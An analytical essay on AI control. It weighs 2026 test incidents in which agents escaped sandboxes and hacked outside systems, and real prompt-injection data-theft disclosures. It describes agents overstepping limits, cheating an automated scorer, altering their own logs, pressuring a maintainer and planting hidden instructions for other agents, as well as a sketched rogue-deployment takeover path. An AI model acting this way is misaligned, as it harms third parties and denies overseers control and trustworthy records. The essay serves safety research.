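# What AI agent security incidents show about controlling untrusted future AI

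## Hijacked agents, scheming models and AI control

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that tries to get useful work out of AI models even if they are working against the people who run them. It looks for safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to defeat them. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term in December 2023, according to *AI Control*, an explainer co-written by a Redwood researcher and published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Since then, outsiders have hijacked AI systems with planted text, and in 2026 models under test broke into real organisations' systems without being told to. How much should such incidents change beliefs about whether control would work against a hostile model?

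### Agents and the text they read

The incidents all involve agents, which are AI models that act through tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says they do so "with little to no human oversight", whereas the user of an ordinary chatbot reads each answer before it has any effect.

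The model inside an agent takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Ordinary software supplies it with the developer's instructions and the user's request. When the model writes a command, for instance to open a message, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. After twenty steps, the developer's instructions, the user's request, some web pages and a stranger's email may all be in one sequence of text.

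Nothing in that sequence firmly separates instructions from material to work on. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). The article compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so programmers could prevent the older attack by making sure that whatever a visitor types counts only as data. A language model has no such division to enforce, because it only predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its proper instructions, or by labelling outside text as data. But the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two, and David C thinks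 it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely.

Attackers exploit the gap through prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats the text as instructions. Suppose a landlord gives an AI assistant access to her email and documents and asks it to summarise new messages each morning. One day a stranger's message includes a sentence telling the assistant to send last year's tax return to an outside address. The assistant treats the sentence as part of its job and sends the file. The stranger never touched the landlord's computer, and the assistant had permission to use every tool involved. Security specialists call the theft exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. An assistant that follows an outsider's instructions because of a prompt injection is a hijacked agent.

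David C reports that such attacks are now routinely found in working systems, and OWASP, a body that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. When the aim is theft, the attacker's planted text makes the agent use its legitimate access to a mailbox or document store against the person who granted it.

No such outsider was involved in the test incidents of 2026. Developers commonly test agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that run whatever actions a model proposes and limit their effect on the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI models got past those limits during cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source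 AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases of Claude models entering outside organisations' systems, a count its later assessment raised to four. Late in July, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took what AISI's *Incident Report* calls unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) reports 19 such actions in 122 attempts, with no known real-world harm.

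### Scheming and its neighbours

If no outsider supplied the harmful aim, it may have come from the model. Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers so it can pursue them later.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the most careful account of scheming. A schemer understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards. It cares about what happens after the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. It performs well now because it expects this to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. Carlsmith considers scheming the most frightening form of misalignment because a model that behaves well as part of such a plan has a reason to work actively against anyone trying to discover it. Carlsmith put the chance that a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained by the standard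 methods of 2023, would be a schemer at roughly 25 per cent, and acknowledged that this was a gut estimate.

Other researchers define scheming more loosely, which affects how many incidents they count. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which need not be long-term or concern power. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. That category includes misaligned behaviour without concealment and concealment without misalignment, so the figure is not a count of schemers even on their looser definition. The annotators' guide for *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, uses a stricter definition that requires both a long-term goal of self-protection or power and deliberate hiding. *What We Knew Would Happen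 Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, lists scheming among the behaviours displayed in the 2026 test incidents, but also judges that the agents were absorbed in the task at hand and had no broader goal. Under Carlsmith's definition, agents with no broader goal would not count as scheming.

The assistant could send the landlord's tax return to a stranger for several reasons. If it confused two addresses, it made an error. If its developer was scoring it on how many messages it answered, and it sent attachments to everyone because that raised the score, it cheated on the task. A model that cheats habitually is score-seeking, meaning that it pursues a high score on its current task regardless of instructions or side effects. If a thief got into the landlord's account and asked for the file, the assistant obeyed a malicious user. The assistant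 would be scheming only if it sent the file to serve an aim it had been hiding from its developers, perhaps after months of faultless summaries that earned it wider access.

All of these cases look alike from outside because investigators see only that a file has left the system, and they have to infer the motive. Evidence of deception is not enough to establish it because, as Carlsmith points out, a model interested only in its reward for the current episode may also fake good behaviour, or even try to escape, if that is how to get the reward.

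*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical paper, compares research on AI scheming with earlier decades' attempts to teach apes sign language. Most of those researchers never ruled out the simpler explanation that the apes signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. The paper splits the claim that AI systems scheme into separate claims, including that a system has goals at odds with human ones and that it tends to pursue them of its own accord. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, an agent breaking a rule to finish its task is evidence about its tendencies, but it doesn't show that the agent has a lasting goal.

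### Control and alignment

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* describes two ways to prevent scheming from causing a catastrophe. The first is alignment, which here means ensuring that the model is not scheming. The second is control, which means ensuring that safety measures prevent unacceptable outcomes even if it is. CSET similarly describes an aligned agent as one that does not try to do harm and a controlled agent as one that does not succeed if it tries.

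Relying on alignment alone is a problem because developers mostly judge alignment by behaviour. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so most alignment research in practice means getting systems to behave as intended. A scheming model would behave as intended for as long as that suited its purpose, so one would expect a clean test record from it as well as from a trustworthy model. Control researchers assume that the model may be hostile, without trying to determine whether it is, and ask whether the safeguards would still prevent serious harm.

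Many of the safeguards come from ordinary computer security, such as sandboxes and permission rules. A permission rule might let an agent propose a change to a company's code but require a person to approve it. Another safeguard is a monitor, a model or program that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alarms. Researchers test whether these safeguards hold by running a control evaluation, in which a red team (people or models assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses) plays the part of the hostile model.

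*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* describes another way control differs from ordinary security. Companies restrain outsiders with fixed, automatic limits. For example, nothing a user types into a Facebook post should open another user's private messages. Companies can't restrain their own engineers that way, because engineers need broad access to do their jobs, so colleagues review code and sign off on sensitive commands. The essay argues that an AI agent doing engineering work inside an AI company would need an employee's access, and that agents could outnumber the staff available to check them, which would combine the difficulties of insider and outsider threats. This argument assumes that agents need such access, which the essay offers as a guess. One commenter thought a company could probably get four fifths of the benefit while granting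 a fifth of the access. If that is right, companies could rely much more on fixed limits.

### Whether control would work and whether developers will apply it

Whether the safeguards would work against a scheming model if developers applied them is a separate question from whether developers will apply them. The two questions have different answers and require different evidence, though people often discuss them as a single question about whether control is realistic.

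The first is the technical question of whether a set of defences can hold against a model's abilities. Redwood's researchers are fairly hopeful about the near term. In a passage Pace quotes, they write that AI companies need no fundamental research breakthroughs to control the first AIs capable of transformative work. CSET is more guarded about later AIs, and warns that control as currently conceived might falter against agents with very advanced hacking and strategic skills.

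If Redwood is right about the early systems, much of the near-term risk depends on whether companies will apply safeguards. Safeguards slow down research, use computing power and take up skilled people's time. CSET notes that a company racing its competitors may find any such burdens hard to justify. There are signs that companies already fail to apply simpler measures. Singapore AISI judges that established methods, including monitoring, could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and it calls for research into the organisational processes that leave safeguards missing or half-applied. Its statement covers many kinds of AI incidents, so it supports a general concern about whether safeguards are applied more than a conclusion about any particular break-in.

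A little arithmetic shows why the questions need separate treatment. Suppose that developers avert harm from a schemer only when the safeguards are both in place and effective. Then

P(harm averted) = P(applied) × P(effective, if applied).

Someone who starts with 0.9 for the first factor and 0.8 for the second gets 0.72. News that a leading company had left its monitor switched off might reasonably lower the first factor to 0.6, and the product falls to 0.48. The second factor stays at 0.8, since a monitor that nobody switched on has not failed at anything. A red team that beats a monitor running at full strength would do the reverse. (The numbers are invented, and in practice the factors are not quite independent: a company under pressure may apply a safeguard in a cheaper and weaker form.)

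An incident can therefore provide strong evidence on one question and almost none on the other. IST finds that the 2026 test incidents had three conditions in common: the testers had turned off some of the filters that block misuse, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. These break-ins are therefore weak evidence of what a working monitor would have caught. The evidence about the application of controls also varies. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and disabled some filters to learn what the models could do. That differs from a company wrongly believing that its sandbox was sealed.

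Some of the evidence bears on neither question. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes its own incidents and the UK one to an operational security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The security failure is evidence about how carefully a developer applies its safeguards. The faults in the models are evidence about how likely anyone is to need those safeguards, and that estimate could rise sharply without changing either factor in the calculation.

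## Three readings of the incidents

People who agree on most of the published facts have drawn different conclusions about AI control. Some see the incidents as failures of containment and operations that established security practice can fix. Others see a warning that understates the danger, since the models had no hidden plan and still got through real defences. A third possible reading is that the incidents involved the wrong kind of adversary, and so reveal little about how safeguards would fare against a schemer. Most of the debate has been about the 2026 test incidents, so applying these views to a theft like the landlord's usually means extending the participants' reasoning.

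### Failures of containment

An early case for the containment reading appears in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The exercise was to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, so models that came across real companies' systems mostly treated them as targets. Anthropic conceded that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp, but judged its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model, which gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results.)

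Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and controls, along with continued work on alignment, could overcome this type of risk. It reasoned that someone could have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the logs during them, and that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. The newest of the three models also stopped unprompted once it recognised that a target was real, while the oldest carried on, though Anthropic warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

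The general argument is that the models reached outside systems because their operators had omitted or misconfigured precautions that security engineers already know how to take. Those precautions restrict what an agent can do regardless of its motives, so they would restrict a hostile model too. On this view, the incidents give more reason to doubt the operators than the methods, and the main task in controlling future models is to apply existing practice thoroughly.

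Vivek Haldar makes the engineering case in most detail in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calling the intrusion a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Haldar compares a model to a brain in a vat, which can't affect anything until a harness gives it tools. The harness in OpenAI's tests was deliberately permissive because the researchers wanted to measure raw ability. It also left the agents able to alter the record of their own actions, which made any later reconstruction suspect. Auditors have long prevented this by keeping logs out of reach of the people they audit. Haldar also asks why nobody was monitoring traffic in and out of the sandboxes, a routine precaution for anyone who runs large computer systems. Haldar grants that the models can find intricate routes through complicated systems, but would examine the harness closely before attributing the intrusion to a failure of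 alignment.

Other critics care more about who was responsible. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues in the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. Khlaaf thinks talk of autonomy or intent suits OpenAI because it excuses the company while making its models look powerful. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly says of OpenAI's account that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, blames OpenAI's sloppiness and points out that systems built for such a test are supposed to hack into servers.

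Those arguments are about blame, and they don't establish that the neglected practices would contain a model that was trying to defeat them. Company accounts could also be biased in either direction. A developer may gain from making its models sound formidable, but it may equally gain from blaming its settings for a fault in its models, because it can promise to correct settings within weeks.

OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion partly supplies the further step. The company still recommends the fundamentals, such as giving each user and program only the access it needs, separating systems from one another and requiring strong proof of identity, and it doesn't think that groups of cooperating agents "rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But models can now look for gaps so quickly and thoroughly that nobody should rely on any one control. OpenAI therefore wants several overlapping,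 independent controls for every security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an intruder has to beat all of them at once. It also wants companies to keep attacking their own defences with AI agents, because production systems change constantly and a safe configuration may develop a hole within months.

The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Suppose that an intruder has a one in ten chance of beating each of three controls. If the chances are independent, the probability of beating all three is

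0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If one flaw defeats all three controls, the probability is 0.1, and two of the controls have added nothing. (The figures are invented.) Companies can work towards independence by using different software, credentials and staff for each layer. Independence would be much harder to achieve if a model had helped to write or maintain several of the layers, a possibility that the ordinary security case tends to leave out.

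The containment reading fits prompt injection well. The landlord's assistant had permission to email her documents to anyone. Its developer could make it ask her before it sends a document to an unfamiliar address. David C thinks nobody may ever find a cure for prompt injection, but this rule doesn't depend on one. Strangers would still sometimes hijack the assistant, but the rule would limit what they could take.

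Such a rule would also stop the file from leaving if the cause were a bug or a hidden aim of the model, as long as the landlord checked the request before approving it. The main strength of the containment reading is that, for some limits, the operator doesn't need to know why the agent is misbehaving. Containment works less well as the agent's job gets broader. An assistant that has to send documents to new people all day will ask for confirmation so often that its owner stops paying attention or switches the rule off.

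By the end of the summer, Anthropic's staff seemed less comfortable with the July judgement. In its later account of the incidents, the company blamed faults in its models as well as the operational failure. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Ethan Perez, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that the company should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us", however severe its own incidents were. He added that no developer has a robust solution. That is hard to reconcile with the view that better operational practices would be enough, though they would presumably be part of any solution.

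### A warning that understates the danger

People who see a warning in the incidents can accept that the operators made mistakes, but they are alarmed by how little hostility was involved. The July models were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people, yet they got out of a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and into another company's production systems. Later models will be more capable, and some may have hidden aims, so defences that failed against the July models offer little assurance against them. On this reading, the absence of scheming makes the evidence more worrying, because a scheming model would presumably have been harder to stop.

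The best-known estimate of how much worse things could get comes from Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which says the July intrusion felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The baseline for this estimate was the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent that edited a test so that its work would pass. Ajeya Cotra, who was writing in a personal capacity, works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra is also one of the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI for Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

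This figure is a judgement about distance, not a probability. Cotra places the July incident past the middle of a line that runs from the agent that edits its own test to a takeover. The distance depends on how many agents were involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their misaligned goals were, and how much they deceived. Cotra fears that one more jump of the same size could produce agents that try very hard to maintain what Cotra calls a rogue deployment, a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company.

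Cotra then describes how a rogue deployment might grow. The agents would draw in newer and more capable models and weaken the company's security and monitoring. The company would also be handing more of its work to agents, until the rogue group controlled the development of future AI systems. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the group could seize power. Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of the first step, establishing the deployment, within about six months of August 2026. She doesn't forecast a takeover in that period, though some readers of the essay thought she did.

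A scale like this has no agreed units, so someone could accept all of Cotra's facts and still place the incident only a tenth of the way along, arguing that most of the remaining distance consists of things the July agents hardly attempted, such as planning to keep power or hiding from the people in charge. Cotra concedes that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky", but thinks they easily could have been if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The midpoint seems reasonable if moving from one kind of deception to the other takes only a change of target, but too far along if it takes a new and lasting motive.

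Cotra gives a fairly concrete comparison for one component, the length of the agents' plans. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra recalled that a typical cheat used to take minutes, and that the most ambitious ones in an earlier METR report took hours. The July agents kept up research projects for about five days in the data the investigators saw, and some of those projects might have needed weeks to succeed. Patel had earlier doubted that agents would sustain a conspiracy over something as trivial as a test score, but told Cotra that the investigation had proved many of those doubts wrong.

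Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, worries about how persistent the behaviour is. Hobbhahn spoke to Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, after the UK incident. Agents built on different companies' models had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful, which suggests that the cause isn't a quirk of one company's training. Hobbhahn added that the companies stand to gain billions of dollars by getting rid of the behaviour, "and they still can't do it". Hobbhahn doesn't call the behaviour inevitable, because the science is too immature to settle that. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that recent frontier models show far higher rates of misalignment than their predecessors.

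The researcher Herbie Bradley takes a more hopeful view of the same history. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* reports his point that developers largely stopped earlier models from cheating on coding tests, because nobody wants a coding assistant that cheats. He expects them to patch each new form of cheating in turn. OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, but cheating still increased during the training runs that contributed to the July incident. A good record of removing known cheats is therefore little guide to the ones a more capable model will find next. Hobbhahn has the stronger argument on this point, at least until a developer shows that fixing one kind of cheating prevents others that it never trained against.

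The IST analysis formally rates the incidents at Level 2 on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control. An incident reaches Level 2 when it spreads from a test environment to a production one and several warning signs point to the same underlying problem, in this case agents acquiring resources without authorisation. The rating supports the warning less than it might appear to, because a badly configured sandbox could lead an agent to meet both conditions. Someone who holds the containment reading could therefore accept the rating without changing position. IST considers the UK case the most concerning because the agent combined technical skill with an attempt to pressure a real person, a software maintainer who refused to approve its harmful code.

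Some commentators were reassured by how little damage the models did. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen and argues against it. He says that light rain from the first cloud of a hurricane is no reason to expect a mild hurricane, and that a slight cough doesn't make a cancer harmless. A mild first instance shows that a danger is real, but it is very weak evidence that the danger will stay mild if it grows over time or has many chances to occur.

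Alexander is right that a mild first case offers little reassurance, but the comparisons don't establish how bad later cases will be. Meteorologists know that hurricanes get stronger towards the centre because they have recorded many of them, whereas nobody has observed the full course of AI misalignment. Alexander relies instead on the steady improvement in AI capabilities, which is good evidence about what future systems will be able to do but much weaker evidence about how they will use those abilities.

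A further argument is that a model that seeks only a high score can become more dangerous simply by becoming more capable, because it can then use more drastic ways to secure that score. A post on Redwood Research's blog warns that, as things stand, the same kind of misalignment will be present when AI systems begin to improve themselves. Such a model still seems less dangerous than an equally capable schemer, because it has no reason to behave well for months to win trust. But it could still do something terrible without first forming a secret plan.

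OpenAI's position has elements of both sides. It asks for conventional controls, but its summary also describes the incident as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It paused some of its training to strengthen its defences, which it says came at a significant cost. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* still criticises the company for treating its problem as "mostly prosaic", though it accepts that OpenAI understands it has one.

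On the warning reading, the prompt injection thefts so far may be mild as well, because agents can now be both the attacker and the victim. OpenAI found that its July agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along. One agent paused because an action seemed to be outside its permission, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval that neither had the authority to give. No outsider had planted anything, but the weakness resembles the one in the landlord's assistant. Stokel-Walker reports that agents in the UK tests planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. If agents can both plant instructions and obey them, a single misaligned agent might recruit others that had no misaligned aims to begin with. How often that would work is unknown, and OpenAI found that some of the July agents declined to join in.

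### A different adversary

A third reading is that the safeguards' successes and failures in these incidents are both weak evidence about whether control would work against a schemer. The agents under test were pursuing their assigned tasks, and the hijacked assistants were following a stranger's instructions. None of them was protecting a secret aim of its own, as a schemer would be. That aim would give a schemer reasons to avoid conspicuous attempts that would probably fail and to wait for an opportunity that mattered, so its behaviour would be very different.

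This reading is agnostic, though people sometimes mistake it for reassurance. A shop's record against shoplifters is little evidence of whether it would catch an accountant who had been planning a theft for years. Whether the shop has had no shoplifting or a great deal, its owner gains no reason to trust or suspect the accountant.

Few people have argued for the whole chain, though Bradley comes close. In ndurner's account, Bradley holds that cheating for a score doesn't imply instrumental convergence, the tendency some theorists expect of capable agents to protect themselves, resist correction and acquire resources, whatever their final goals. A commentator who posts as prinz drew the underlying distinction, calling the models "means-misaligned" and not "ends-misaligned" because they took forbidden routes to the goal OpenAI had set and pursued no other. Prinz was mildly reassured that models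 which had been loose for days seemed to have looked only for test answers. Both argued that the incident was less alarming than it looked, but in ndurner's telling, neither said it was poor evidence about whether safeguards would contain a schemer.

They also made these remarks in July, before the investigators published. Cotra later told Patel that the agents did many things for broad, opportunistic reasons, such as improving their access to the internet because it might be useful to the group. Acquiring such general capabilities is part of what theorists mean by instrumental convergence. It doesn't amount to a hidden long-term aim, so the distinction between means and ends still holds. But the stronger claim that the models showed no drive to acquire resources is hard to maintain. The blog's author had already seen a gap in the optimistic case. Although the models did not resist when people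 contained them, a less compliant successor could go undetected in a test that models are already gaming.

Several others have supported the first premise but drawn their own conclusions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the OpenAI models had never strayed from their assigned goal and had shown no sign of scheming or trying to mislead their users. He said this on 22 July, five weeks before the investigators reported that agents had tried to fool the automated scorer. He concluded that the field needs more outside visibility into AI companies before things go wrong. Newport also denied that any agent had gone rogue, but did so to criticise OpenAI's carelessness. Anthropic saw no evidence that its models had pursued a goal of their own, and used that to support its case about containment.

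Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to the phrase "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Stokel-Walker. AI systems have long found shortcuts that satisfy the literal goal but violate its purpose. In these tests, people had built agents to find weaknesses and put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. Calling the result rogue behaviour hides those human decisions. If Mitchell is right, the incidents contain no rebellion to compare with a schemer's. Mitchell sees the more immediate danger in people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

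Mitchell's remark describes what the agents were asked to do better than it describes everything they did. Stokel-Walker notes that some of the UK agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. An instruction to hack a practice target doesn't cover pressuring a stranger. Mitchell could reply that such systems can be expected to take unintended shortcuts. That would be a fair explanation of the cause, but it wouldn't show that the operators had asked for the behaviour.

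Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that phrases in Patel's writing on the incident, such as "giddy with excitement", make the agents sound too human. Cotra replied in the interview that developers train these models on human writing and then reward them for reaching goals by inventive means, so it would be silly not to talk about their motives. For control, the choice of words matters less than predictions about what the agents will do. Someone who refuses to call the agents deceptive still has to predict whether they will alter their records the next time it helps their score.

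Cotra's estimate is alarming, but Cotra also supplies one of the best premises for the different-adversary reading. The July agents hardly thought about people. They put great effort into fooling an automated scorer and very little into deceiving the humans who were supposed to oversee them, which Cotra told Patel was perhaps the most important mitigating factor. A schemer, by definition, would think about its overseers. If the July agents were nearly indifferent to human attention, their eventually being caught is weak evidence that people would catch a model that cared about human attention.

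That inference is sound for detection but much weaker for containment. If a sandbox has a flaw that lets an agent onto the internet, a schemer could use the same flaw without any new ability. An incident can therefore show that a barrier was too weak for any capable adversary without showing whether a monitor would have noticed a careful one. The difference in motives doesn't justify dismissing everything about the incidents.

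Prompt-injection thefts look even less informative on this reading. The landlord's assistant had a harmful aim only while the stranger's message was in its context, whereas a schemer would keep its aim from one task to the next. The attack success rate for prompt injection measures how easily outside text can redirect a model, not how loyal the model is otherwise. A developer could train a model to ignore every planted instruction and still have a schemer. Resisting outsiders might even help a schemer, since it would protect its plans from interference and make it look trustworthy.

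Anyone who holds that a break-in by score-seeking models isn't evidence that control would fail against a schemer should also accept that a year without break-ins isn't evidence that it would succeed. Companies would need another way to find out whether control would work against a schemer, and the obvious candidate is a control evaluation.

### Where the readings part

Much of the argument fits more than one reading. Nobody mentioned above defends running powerful agents without monitoring, and most agree that the test models were pursuing an assigned task in ways their operators hadn't intended. The readings differ on four points.

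1. *Whether defences against an adversary outside the model also work against an adversary inside it.* The containment reading depends on a large overlap, so that a rule which stops a hijacked assistant from sending a file would also stop a hostile one. People who think the incidents involved a different adversary expect the overlap to be small, because a schemer would have legitimate access, knowledge of the safeguards and time to wait.

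2. *Whether the safeguards failed or were missing in the Hugging Face intrusion.* The containment reading gains if the important ones were switched off, and the warning reading gains if the models defeated ones that were running. OpenAI reports some of each: its monitors were not running on these tests, but its sandbox was in place and the models got out of it.

3. *Whether models that cheat or overreach predict models that scheme.* Cotra's estimate presupposes that today's behaviour can develop into something worse through greater scale, ambition and deceptiveness. Bradley expects developers to remove each form of cheating as it appears. If cheating and scheming have separate causes, even a steep rise in cheating would leave the probability of scheming about where it was.

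4. *What red-team results can show about a future adversary.* A control evaluation can put a hostile player in the model's place, which none of the incidents did. Someone who holds the containment reading can treat a good result as confirmation that the defences work. Someone who holds the warning reading will ask whether today's red team is anywhere near as capable as the model it stands in for. People who dismiss the incidents as evidence have the most at stake in the answer, because without red-team results they would have almost nothing to go on.

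## An adversary outside the model and an adversary inside it

Much of the practical experience of defending agents comes from prompt injection, in which an outsider can reach the agent only through text. A scheming model would itself be the adversary and would have the agent's permissions from the start. Work on prompt injection prepares companies for scheming only to the extent that the same defences stop both, so a company that reliably blocks prompt injection could still have little protection against its own model.

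### What planted text has exposed

Most of the published cases are demonstrations. Security researchers found a weakness, showed what a thief could have taken and told the company responsible.

The best known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that outsiders could have used the flaw to obtain private information from a user's earlier chats, even if the user never opened the attacker's message. The firm Aim Security discovered the flaw and, according to Willison (2025), reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft announced a fix in June and rated the flaw critical. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft also said that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data.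 Outsiders can't easily check this, but none of the three accounts names anyone who lost data.

The security firm PromptArmor published four more disclosures between 7 and 15 January 2026, which Breached.company, a security consultant's blog, describes. The email program Superhuman exposed the text of recent messages, some of them financial, legal or medical. Notion AI exposed an employer's hiring notes, with salary expectations and comments on candidates. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on files on the user's computer, exposed documents containing loan estimates and partial social security numbers. A flaw in IBM's coding agent Bob meant an outsider could run malicious software on the user's machine if the user had chosen a permissive setting.

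The blog calls these "production exploits", which is too strong for Bob, since IBM was still testing it with a closed group. The blog doesn't identify any customer of the four companies who lost anything, but it is more informative about how the companies responded. Superhuman treated the report as a security incident and quickly disabled the vulnerable features. Notion dismissed PromptArmor's report in December, then confirmed the problem and fixed it within a day of publication. Anthropic launched Cowork with a flaw it had known about since October 2025, when another researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported it. IBM said it had no record of anyone notifying it. These responses are evidence about whether companies apply the safeguards they have, and they suggest large differences between companies.

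In April 2026, Capsule Security reported that outsiders could extract sensitive corporate data from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Both companies issued patches. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies this as harm that actually occurred. But an AI system wrote the entry, which carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The entry also describes a discovery by researchers and names no victim, so counting such entries would probably overstate the number of thefts.

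In April 2026 Google's security staff published the results of a search for real attacks in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion public web pages a month. They searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent behind each one and then checked the results by hand. Many of the early hits were articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts by businesses to get AI assistants to recommend them and requests for AI agents to stay away. A small number tried to steal data, but these were unsophisticated, and some seemed to be experiments by the websites' owners. A few others tried to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page, which Google thought unlikely to work. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attempts to become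 more common and more skilful.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Sewani told the magazine that an agent with more privileges can do more damage, and that one that can only summarise pages poses little risk.

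Google and Forcepoint both counted text that attackers had planted, but not the agents that obeyed it. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) cites their reports as proof that attackers are already carrying out such attacks on working systems and extracting data. This claim, made by an executive at Kiteworks, a company that protects corporate data, goes well beyond what Google found.

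Google's numbers could also understate the danger. The archive omits most social media and contains no private email, which was the route used in EchoLeak. A thief targeting a particular company has no reason to post the planted text on a public website. Freestone is right that the theft would be hard to see, because a hijacked agent uses its ordinary channels and the company's security software may not flag anything unusual. The lack of named victims in these reports is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

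On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its own AI tools in the attack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from the company's own account, that the hackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October they used the internal AI tool and a computer they already controlled to take over the systems of two more developers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element, and said of the other steps that "None of it required a model".

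Neither account says whether this was prompt injection. The hackers may have planted text that the tool treated as instructions. But they already had access to an employee's computer, so they could also have typed requests into the tool as the employee would. In that case, making the tool resistant to planted text would not have helped. Until Binance or an investigator explains what the tool did, the theft tells us little about prompt injection, though it is good evidence that an internal AI tool can be useful to a thief.

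### The confused deputy and the confinement problem

Computer scientists worried about both kinds of adversary long before language models existed. Norm Hardy described the problem of a hijacked agent in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user told the compiler to save some of its output under the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the records.

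The compiler acted for both Tymshare and the user, and it used the authority it had from Tymshare to carry out a request from a user who lacked that authority. It did this without being malicious. Hardy's remedy was to attach permission to the request itself. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to give the compiler a token, called a capability, that both identified the file and granted the right to write to it.

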